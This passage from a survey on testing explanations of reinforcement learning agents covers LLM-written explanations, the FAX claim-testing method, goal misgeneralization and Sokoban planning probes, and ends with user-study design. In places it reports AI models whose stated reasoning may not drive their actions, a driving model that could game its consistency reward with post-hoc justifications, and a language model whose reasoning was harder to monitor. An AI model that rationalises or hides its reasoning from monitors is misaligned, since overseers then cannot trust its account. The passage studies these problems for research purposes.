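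Belouadah and colleagues also scored fidelity, meaning whether the text mentions the features that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. This compares one explanation with another, and the ranking may itself misrepresent the policy. An explanation that scored 0 for soundness automatically scored 0 for fidelity, so both measures favour explanations in which the agent acts sensibly. "It went left because the wall is blue" could be exactly right about a faulty agent, but it couldn't get full marks for soundness because it doesn't connect LEFT to the agent's goal.

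### Explaining or remembering

A language model has probably read about LunarLander, so it could describe a typical crash without relying much on the one in the prompt. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested for this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (2026). They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain 44 failed LunarLander landings and 47 failures in Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross icy ground without falling into a hole. For LunarLander, the models received the state, action and reward at each of the last 50 steps of the episode. The researchers then disguised the game by removing its name and reversing the description of the state.

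When the game was disguised, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 gave explanations that were less correct, but more concise and no less helpful. DeepSeek-R1's explanations became more correct. The researchers think GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 may have drawn on memorised knowledge of the game, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the recorded steps.

That is plausible, but knowing that the numbers describe a spacecraft also helps a model interpret them, so a drop in correctness doesn't prove that it had been repeating memorized material. The differences were modest, and the researchers acknowledge that their disguise may not have fully suppressed the models' prior knowledge. GPT-5 also scored all the explanations, including its own. One of the researchers reviewed its scores and found them mostly reliable. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, though, language models judging explanations tended to overlook vague or missing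 reasons when the rest was fluent and partly correct.

Even a correct account of a failure may not explain the policy. For example, "It failed because it had no key" doesn't explain why the agent went LEFT at the fork.

### Testing claims before the user reads them

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, let a language model experiment on the policy it is explaining. Their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), first writes a draft using tools such as Shapley-based feature scores and a HIGHLIGHTS summary of the episode. It then treats the draft as a set of hypotheses:

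1. Split the draft into separate claims. One might be that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron.
2. Pick out the claims that rest only on approximate tools or on the language model's general knowledge.
3. Plan up to three tests for each of these claims, choosing tests that could contradict it.
4. Edit the state, for example by removing the iron, and run the policy to see which action it takes. The method can also search for changes to the state that alter the action.
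5. Keep the claims that the results support, remove or rewrite those they refute, and leave out or qualify the rest.

If the agent still makes the pickaxe when there is no iron, the method drops the claim or rewrites it. Developers can use similar interventions to check other kinds of explanation.

A draft explanation of the agent's choice at the fork might read "It went LEFT because of the key, which opens the door." If the agent follows the wall colour, removing the key from a blue-walled room would not change its action, so the writer would cut the claim about the key. A claim about the agent's purpose is harder to test, because editing the state shows what the policy does in a different room but not which later reward the agent expects.

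Kim and colleagues tested FAX in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained three policies with different rewards: Diamond Seeker, Item Hoarder and Pacifist, which loses reward for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each combining a policy, a state and a question, such as "When will the model sleep?" Because the policies have different priorities, an explanation based on general knowledge of Crafter may be wrong about a particular policy.

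The researchers score an explanation's faithfulness by having a language model read it and write five predictions. Each prediction states which action the policy should take after a specific change to the state. The researchers then make each change, run the policy and calculate the share of correct predictions. The language model also rates the explanation's fluency and informativeness.

| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
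|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Dashboard of raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without testing claims | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but they had the lowest faithfulness score. Adding tools alone made little difference. Asking the model to reflect on its draft didn't help either, so the improvement seems to come from testing the claims rather than from a second draft.

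### Why 0.46 is not the share of true statements

The score is based on the evaluator's five predictions, however many statements the explanation contains. The evaluator can make a wrong prediction from a true statement. Suppose an explanation contains the true statement that the agent at the fork follows the wall colour. The evaluator might correctly predict RIGHT if the wall turns grey, but wrongly predict RIGHT for a blue-walled room without a key because it assumes that no sensible agent would enter the passage. A prediction based on a false statement can also be correct if the policy would have taken that action for another reason.

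The tests also differ because the evaluator bases them on each explanation's claims. An explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.40 when the evaluator scored its explanations again with new predictions, and to 0.28 with a smaller evaluator. FAX still came first in both cases, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how much of an explanation is true.

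The comparison may still make FAX look better than it is. FAX checks claims by editing states, and the benchmark scores explanations the same way, so FAX's answers are likely to contain the kind of information the evaluator needs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give any other method the same number of extra queries without aiming those queries at specific claims. No people took part, so the benchmark doesn't show whether FAX helps users predict what an agent will do.

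The researchers also tested FAX on programs that classify people from tables of data, for example by their risk of reoffending. On these familiar tasks, a language model without tools scored 0.74 for faithfulness and FAX scored 0.70, where chance is 0.5. The researchers then retrained each program without its most important input. The score of the model without tools fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while FAX scored 0.71. The earlier score of the model without tools was probably due partly to prior information about what such programs usually do.

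FAX requires an editable state and permission to run the policy on it. It also processes about 38,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, 2.6 times as many as the version without tests. The delay may be acceptable for a developer at the fork, but a person working beside the agent may need an answer sooner.

### Agents that write their reasoning first

Vision-language-action models control robots and cars from camera images. Some write out their reasoning before producing a movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a model's performance from reasoning that reflects how it chose its action.

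Researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, on 200 examples. One had learned from demonstrations, and the other had also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed substantially and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The version trained with reinforcement learning often planned a path closer to an expert driver's even when its reasoning was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. The researchers call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. The comparison shows that better driving doesn't guarantee better explanations, but it can't show what improved the driving.

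Foutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness is consistency that an observer can check from the model's inputs and outputs. The description should fit the image, the justification should follow from the description, the stated manoeuvre should follow from the justification, and the path should match both. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the text to cause the action. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in the model's reasoning, the car should turn right even if the image is unchanged.

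A mechanistically faithful model would pass every perfect consistency check, but passing them all doesn't prove that a model is mechanistically faithful. An agent at the fork might write "There is a key, so I will go LEFT" when the wall colour determines its choice. In every training room with a key, the sentence would fit both the room and the action. To test this, the developer could change the text to "There is no key" without changing the room. If the agent still went LEFT, the sentence probably wasn't driving its choice.

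Such interventions are hard to use during training, so the researchers trained a second model, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies and used its scores as a reward. By their measure, the resulting driving model was 4% more faithful than one trained to match its actions to its reasoning and 18% more faithful than one trained to reduce path errors. It still drove competitively and was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to rare situations in artificially edited images.

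The edited images test whether the model responds to changes in the scene, which is stronger evidence than a consistent explanation, but they don't test whether changing the text would change the action. A model could also increase its consistency reward by writing a better justification for a path it had chosen in some other way.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* of its language model GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

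### Inferring what a language model was rewarded for

Developers can also look for a language model's objectives in its training instead of in what it writes about itself. Reinforcement learning often gives the model one score for a complete response, so the score doesn't show which earlier choices led to it. The score usually comes from another model, and developers may not know exactly what raises that model's scores.

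Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to describe the reward in plain language. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs the reward scores and copies of the language model saved at different points in training. It builds a list of objectives as follows:

1. Find prompts where the current list does worst at predicting the reward.
2. Show another language model how the responses to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to suggest objectives that describe the change.
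3. Choose the suggestion that most improves the prediction.
4. Check that language-model judges can score responses consistently from its description, and that the scores follow a regular trend over training.
5. Add the objective if it passes, and repeat until the list reaches the chosen length.

The list approximates the original reward like this:

r(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), …, rₖ(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r₁ to rₖ are its scores on the k objectives, and C is a simple function that combines them, such as a weighted sum.

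Chen and colleagues report that their lists captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour for popular open-source reward models. In a case study of safety training, Obj-Disco revealed that the reward also encouraged the model to discuss illegal acts more permissively, which other methods rarely detected. A developer could use such a finding to correct the reward before training another model.

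A list that predicts the reward well may still misdescribe what the model learned, just as a rule about the key fits every training room even if the agent follows the wall colour. The list also can't explain why the model gave a particular answer, because it describes what training encouraged over many responses.

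## Testing whether an explanation is true of the policy

A developer who has an explanation, such as a saliency map, a chart of expected rewards or a paragraph of text, still has to test whether it is true of the agent. The test depends on whether the explanation describes which features of the state lead to which action, the rewards or states the agent predicts, or the computation inside the network that produces those actions and predictions.

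| Explanation at the fork | What it describes | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "It goes LEFT when there is a key" | The choice | The agent goes RIGHT in a room with a key |
| "It expects +10 on the fifth move" | The forecast | The agent's own estimate for that move is close to 0 |
| "It plans a route to the door and takes the first step" | The computation | Altering the route inside the network doesn't change its moves |

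An explanation can be right about one part of an agent and wrong about another. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right end. Each agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated values. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. All 114 times that an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

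"It is heading for the wall" therefore fits the critic's value estimates, but the actor's choices are better described by "it is going right". A developer who relied on the value estimates would have expected the agent to stop. Neither explanation involves the coin, whose presence made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

### A procedure for testing an explanation

Atrey and colleagues' experiments on saliency maps and the FAX method for checking written explanations both use parts of the following procedure:

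1. Write down what the agent should do or expect in particular states if the explanation is right.
2. Do the same for rival explanations, and pick states where the predictions differ.
3. Check that each edited state is possible and that the edit changes nothing else.
4. Run the policy in those states, repeatedly if chance plays a part, and record its actions. To test a forecast, record the agent's estimates instead.
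5. Count the correct predictions, and compare the total with what someone could predict without the explanation.

Step 2 matters most, because ordinary test runs may contain no states that separate the rivals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define such states for agents that may be pursuing the wrong goal. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and a proxy goal, which would lead to much the same behaviour in training, is to reach the corner. A level θ is non-distinguishing if

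argmax V_proxy(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V_intended(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in that level under the given goal. The formula means that every policy best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese. A mouse that does well in such levels could be pursuing either goal. Moving the cheese away from the corner makes the level distinguishing.

For step 3, it helps to edit the game itself instead of the picture the agent receives. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, do this for Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory. The game then draws the new screen and continues from there.

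The comparison in step 5 prevents an explanation from getting credit for predictions that anyone could make. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that ignored the coin still got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its way. A normally trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, possibly because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Picking up the coin in more than half of the levels is therefore poor evidence that an agent is aiming for it.

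### Applying the procedure at the fork

If the agent at the fork follows the wall colour, the developer can't tell from the training rooms whether "it goes left for the key" or "it goes left for the blue wall" is true. The developer has to add test rooms with the two combinations of key and wall colour that training left out.

| Room | Key explanation predicts | Wall explanation predicts | The agent goes |
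|---|---|---|---|
| Key, blue wall | LEFT | LEFT | LEFT |
| No key, grey wall | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| Key, grey wall | LEFT | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| No key, blue wall | RIGHT | LEFT | LEFT |
| **Correct predictions** | **2 of 4** | **4 of 4** | |

Someone who always guessed LEFT would also get two out of four right. So would someone who assumed the agent takes the best action in every room, because that assumption leads to the same four predictions as the key explanation. The key explanation therefore gives the developer no information beyond what a person who knows the rules would already expect of a competent agent.

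Testing mostly in training rooms can hide this. If the developer tested 98 training rooms and one room with each of the two new combinations, the key explanation would score 98%. A separate score for the two new rooms would show that it was wrong in both.

The agent's forecast has to be tested separately. Suppose its Q-values also depend only on the wall's colour. In a blue-walled room without a key, it still forecasts 5.751 for LEFT, although LEFT is worth −0.81 there. "It expects to open the door" is then true of the agent, even though the door will stay shut, but "It expects to open the door because it has seen a key" is false. In a grey-walled room with a key, the agent forecasts −0.81 for LEFT, which is worth 5.751, and takes the coin instead.

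### Shortcuts in trained agents

Agents learn shortcuts like this in practice. In Atari Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, so an agent can locate the ball by watching the paddle. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested that agents trained against such an opponent might do this.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence from agents that list the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree. In one example, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99.

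The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the tree-based agents and ordinary neural networks dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the neural networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, the tree-based agents learned to play whether or not the opponent was visible.

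Hiding a paddle also produces a screen the agent has never seen, so the agent might fail simply because the screen is unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues describe a variant that avoids part of this problem. The opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, so the opponent's position no longer shows where the ball is. Agents did worse in this version too.

Blüml and colleagues made similar changes to other games, mostly ones that should make the task easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. They tested people on 15 altered games (the paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants). People clearly improved on 13 of them, did slightly worse on one and noticeably worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance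 on 10 of the 15.

The researchers conclude that the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The human results make it hard to attribute the drops to harder games. But a drop shows only that an agent depended on something that changed, not what it depended on. For example, an agent that has learned to time its crossing between moving cars may have no trained response to stationary ones, which is a different fault from following an irrelevant cue. The Pong result is more informative because the researchers had a specific explanation to test.

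Langosco and colleagues found a shortcut especially relevant to late rewards in agents that moved through mazes containing keys and chests. The agents were rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The explanation "It collects keys so that it can open chests" fits the training mazes but wrongly predicts that the agent will stop collecting keys once it has enough.

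It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. In another of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. However, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

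Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, either one kind of object or two kinds in succession. They then tested every agent in mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, running 100 episodes per pair. From three quarters of the results, they calculated a score for each object, much like a chess rating, and modelled the agent's preference as

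P(A rather than B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects that weren't in their training. This is good evidence about their choices, but it doesn't show that the network calculates anything like a score.

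Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. An explanation based only on an agent's latest rewards may therefore leave out part of the reason for its behaviour.

### Why training leaves shortcuts in place

Regret is the best possible expected return minus the expected return of the agent's policy. At the fork, the wall-following agent's regret is zero in both kinds of training room, so training does not discourage the shortcut. But its regret is 4.751 in a grey-walled room with a key and 1.81 in a blue-walled room without one.

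A few distinguishing rooms might not be enough to correct it. If 1% of the training rooms had a key and a grey wall, following the wall would lower the agent's average discounted return by only about 1.4%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels is no more than ε, training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level.

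The proof shows only that this can happen. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find coins anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on levels chosen by an adversary, a program that searches for high regret, meaning that the agent's return falls far below the best possible return. In their experiments, this made agents more robust to the problem but didn't always prevent it. A developer could use a similar search after training to find test states without first guessing the shortcut. At the fork, the search would pick the grey-walled room with a key. It needs a reliable reward and a good estimate of the best possible return, which may be hard to get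 in a large task.

### Looking for a plan inside the network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The explanation "The agent is pushing the box down so that it can push it right later" describes a plan. An observer can't tell from the moves alone whether the agent's network contains such a plan or has learned a good response to each position.

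Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a Sokoban agent that has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. Its network has three layers and goes through them three times before every move. They investigated it in three stages:

1. **Probe for future moves.** A probe is a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it.
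2. **Watch the plan form.** The researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows formed routes that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes changed when a route was blocked. Making the agent stand still for five steps at the start gave the network time to improve them.
3. **Alter the plan.** The researchers changed the activations to represent a different route and checked whether the agent followed it.

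The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board, which suggests that the network had worked out something about its future moves. To alter the plan, the researchers used the probe's own weights. If g is the list of activations for a square and w is the probe's list of weights for "down", the altered activations are

g′ = g + w

This pushes the network towards representing "down" at that square. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They marked the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the correct direction. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

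| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes are an important control. They sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time in most of the tests, which makes the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer less impressive than it would look alone.

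Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a more direct record of the plan in a network of the same design. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels as "path channels", in which a high number at a square means that the agent or a box will later move from there in a particular direction.

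Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. There were more than 37 path channels, but erasing only a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to make the agent take a different action by changing its activations. Changing the channels for box movement worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely varied with the plan.

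The 20.7% is consistent with the high success rates in Bush and colleagues' tests of the agent's route. The channels for the agent's own movement affect its choice only when it isn't pushing a box, and those tests used special levels where the agent had a long walk before reaching any boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary levels.

Their work also shows how an explanation can predict a choice but misdescribe the computation. The network extends possible routes a few squares at a time, and the agent takes the shorter one because it usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent loses 0.1 for every step, and this penalty may be why training produced the mechanism. An explanation that the agent compares the routes' total penalties would also predict the shorter route, but it would be wrong, because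 the path channels don't record the length of a route.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers run a more demanding test. The agent had trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares. When they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40 × 40 level. Even so, they couldn't find a clear role for 21 of the 96 channels.

### What a passed test leaves open

The wall explanation correctly predicted the agent's action in all four rooms, but so would "it goes LEFT unless the wall is grey". Testing the agent in a room with a green wall would distinguish the two. Every set of tests leaves out some states, and a developer can rule out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of or that a search happens to find.

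Some rival explanations make the same predictions in every room. For example, one network might connect blue walls directly to LEFT, while another forecasts what will happen in the passage and wrongly assumes that a blue wall means the door will open. The difference wouldn't matter to someone who only needs to predict the agent, but it would matter to a developer trying to repair it, because correcting the forecast would fix only the network that relies on it.

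Probes can mislead too. A probe trained to detect the key in the training rooms would seem to work perfectly even if the network recorded only the wall colour, so the developer would also have to test the probe in the two missing combinations. Even if the probe did detect the key, the network might never use that information. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, argues that only changing an internal representation and watching the effect can show whether the model uses it.

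Changing activations raises a problem similar to that of impossible rooms. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that common ways of altering a network often produce activations outside its normal range. These can trigger pathways that play no part in the network's usual behaviour, which can make a wrong explanation seem correct. Comparing the altered activations with ones recorded during normal play is therefore worthwhile.

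A successful change also doesn't show why the agent acted as it did on a particular occasion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes the effect of altering a representation from whether a particular behaviour would have occurred without it. Inserting a route to the door might make the agent go LEFT, but when the agent goes LEFT in a given room, it might have done so without the route because a separate part of the network responds to the blue wall. To find out, the developer would have to remove the route in that room and run the policy again.

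These internal tests are also hard to apply to larger agents. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but did not settle whether agents in general learn to plan. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), research on the internal workings of language-model agents has covered only toy environments and static settings, so the mechanisms behind these agents' failures in realistic tasks remain largely unknown.

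## Designing a user study

A faithful explanation can still leave people with a false belief. Suppose the supervisor at the fork sees the agent's correct forecast for LEFT, −0.81 for the tile and 6.561 for the door. If she has never heard of discounting, she might read −0.81 as an 81% chance of a burn. Comparing the forecast with the policy would not reveal this mistake, because the forecast is right. A researcher can find it only by giving people the explanation and testing what they do with it.

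Researchers often skip user studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that some researchers saw no need to test a method they called explainable by design. Others assumed that explanations were clear if they were short or written in ordinary language. Suh and colleagues also cite evidence that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand explanation methods they helped to develop.

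### How many papers include a user study

Roughly a quarter of papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents have tested their explanations with people. A survey by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) found user studies in 12 of 49 papers. According to Towers and colleagues, the 2024 version of that survey found them in 16 of 74. Bekkemoen's *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (2023) reviewed 189 studies, most of them published by mid-2022. In its table of methods that explain a finished agent, 31 of 108 entries had a user study.

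A newer count covers explainable AI as a whole. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers from the past decade and could confirm a human evaluation in only 128, or 0.7%. This is probably too low, because they read only papers whose title or abstract had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". "Study" was not on the list, so they would have missed a paper that mentioned only a "user study". They argue that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to just 7%.

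### Why ratings are not enough

Gyevnar and Towers distinguish subjective measures, in which people report their own confidence, understanding or satisfaction, from objective ones, which record what people do. Objective measures include the accuracy of people's predictions and the score of a human and an agent working together. Qing and colleagues instead call every measure that involves people subjective, even prediction accuracy, and reserve "objective" for measures such as the agent's return.

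The explanation people rate highest may not be the one that helps them most. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving study, people rated simplified text more useful than a decision tree but made better predictions with the tree. Towers and colleagues found that people's ratings of an explanation were a poor guide to how well they identified the agent's goal. Ratings also depend on how the researcher words the question.

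Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may not use an accurate explanation that they dislike. Alabdulkarim and colleagues, for example, followed their prediction tasks with ratings of seven qualities, including usefulness, precision and trust. Comparing the ratings with the prediction results shows whether people know when an explanation has helped them.

### Tasks that can be scored

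Gyevnar and Towers compare several objective tasks. The table adds two tasks that other researchers have used: choosing the better agent and finding the cause of a failure.

| Task | What counts as success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Naming the action the agent takes | Often easy to guess |
| Identify the goal | Picking the agent's goal from a list | Researchers must train an agent for each goal |
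| Identify the next sub-goal | Naming what the agent will try to do over the next few moves | No agreed way to establish the right answer |
| Change the agent's action | Picking a change to the state that makes the agent act differently | Finding the smallest change can take a lot of computation |
| Choose the better agent | Picking the agent with the higher average return | "Better" needs a definition that participants know |
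| Find the cause of a failure | Naming the fault | Researchers must know the fault, usually because they planted it |
| Work in a team | A higher joint score, or fewer clashes with the agent | A team can do well without an explanation |

Predicting the next action is a weak test of whether people understand late rewards. A participant could learn from a few clips that the agent goes LEFT at the fork when there is a key, and then predict every turn without knowing that the door exists. Inside the passage, the agent always goes FORWARD, so participants can predict that too. Asking for the next five actions wouldn't help much, because participants could predict those from the same patterns.

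Asking participants to pick the agent's goal from a list can be a better test if the listed goals differ in their later rewards. For example, an agent trained to reach the door and one rewarded only for picking up the key could both go LEFT, but a forecast that shows when the reward arrives would let participants tell them apart. The goals have to be chosen carefully, though, because other cues can give them away. In Towers and colleagues' study, only one of the four goals had negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from a minus sign. The explanation also mustn't state the goal outright.

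Asking participants to choose the better of two agents tests whether they understand late rewards if the agents differ only later. For example, both might go LEFT, but one then opens the door while the other waits in front of it forever. Asking participants to find the cause of a failure can also test this. An agent that takes the coin in a grey-walled room with a key might be following the wall colour, or its discount factor might be so low that it values the door less than the coin. Both faults lead to the same action, and a participant needs to understand the delay to recognise the second. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) used a broader version of this task, testing how far explanations helped developers identify abnormal behaviour and limitations in agents that drove cars or fought battles in StarCraft II.

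People working with an agent may need to know only its next few moves, so a good joint score doesn't show that they understood its goal. But Gyevnar and Towers also count oversight as teamwork, and a researcher can design an oversight task around the delay. In the fork example, half the missions could end after three moves and half after ten. Without discounting, LEFT has an expected return of −1 in the short missions and 9 in the long ones, while the coin is always worth 1. A supervisor who always lets the agent go LEFT would be right half the time, and to do better would have to know when the door gives its reward. Such tests are uncommon. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) found that studies rarely measure whether explanations improve decisions.

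Researchers can also time the answers in any of these tasks. Answer times are easy to collect, but they vary widely, and a quick answer may be careless.

### Comparison groups

People who know the game may get many answers right without help. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that sees no explanation. This group's answers also show whether some questions are easy to guess.

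Another group can receive an uninformative explanation, since people who see a chart may do better simply because they look at the screen for longer or try harder. At the fork, this group could read "The agent chose LEFT because it rated LEFT more highly", which is true of any agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value. If the group with the real forecast does no better, the information in the forecast probably isn't helping. A chart copied from the wrong room would be a poor substitute, because it could mislead people and make the real chart look good by comparison. Suh and colleagues found several studies in which the rival explanation was similarly weak, with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

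Researchers then have to decide whether each person sees one explanation or several. Alabdulkarim and colleagues gave each of their 81 participants one type (a between-participants design). Towers and colleagues showed all four types to each of 100 people (a within-participants design). The within-participants design needs fewer people because comparing each person with themselves removes differences in skill. But participants may carry over what they learn from one explanation to the next. Someone who discovers the door from a video will still know about it when they see the saliency map. Showing the explanations in random order, as Towers and colleagues did, stops one type from always benefiting but doesn't remove the effect. Separate groups are safer at the fork, where there is only one fact to learn.

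### New states and faulty agents

Testing people on the situations they have just seen may measure only their memory. The test should include new states, including some where a plausible misunderstanding leads to the wrong answer, such as the grey-walled room with a key. Drawing the states from a large pool keeps one easy question from deciding the result. Towers and colleagues used 80 combinations of game screen and goal for each explanation and collected five answers to each.

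The study should also include faulty agents. Suppose participants review 20 choices, 10 good and 10 bad, and decide which to overrule:

| Explanation | Bad choices overruled | Good choices overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 60% |
| One that only increases trust | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| One that reveals faults | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 80% |

If the study had included only the good choices, the explanation that increases trust would have scored 100% and the other two conditions 80%, so the researchers would have recommended the worst of the three. Reporting the two kinds of error separately also matters because faults are usually much rarer in practice than in a study. When 99% of choices are good, overruling a fifth of the good ones could do more harm than catching the faults prevents.

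### Participants, checks and confidence

The participants should resemble the intended users. Suh and colleagues found many studies that tested explanations meant for pilots, doctors or security experts on students. Other studies relied on two or three experts, and 13 of the 128 papers didn't say how many people took part. Students may be suitable for testing whether a chart is readable, but their results can't show whether a doctor would make better decisions with it.

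Comprehension checks test whether people understand the task and the format of the explanation. Towers and colleagues removed anyone who got both introductory questions wrong and asked another question about each type of explanation. Attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, catch people who click through without reading. Towers and colleagues didn't include any but say they would next time.

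Researchers should report how many people each check removed from each group. If a confusing explanation causes a third of its group to fail a check, the people who remain may be unusually capable, and their scores would make the explanation look better than it is.

Recording participants' confidence after every answer also helps, because a single rating at the end can't show which wrong answers they were sure of. Towers and colleagues did this on a five-point scale. If two explanations lead to the same number of mistakes, the one that makes people surer of their mistakes is more dangerous. Gyevnar and Towers warn that strong false beliefs can leave people worse off than having no explanation.

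### Deciding the analysis in advance

A study with several groups, tasks and ratings allows many comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. Preregistration means publishing the main measure, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the analysis before collecting any data.

One of Towers and colleagues' smaller analyses shows why this matters. For each of the four explanations, they tested whether people took different amounts of time over right and wrong answers. One test gave a p-value of 0.029, below the usual threshold of 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 2.9% of the time if there were no real difference. But across four independent tests with no real differences, the chance of at least one result below the threshold is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0125, and this result would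 not meet it.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose people without an explanation choose correctly 50% of the time, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 65%. They accept a 5% chance of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). Assume for now that every answer comes from a different person.

1. Work out how much the answers vary. For a proportion p, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p). This gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for one group and 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 for the other, or 0.4775 together.
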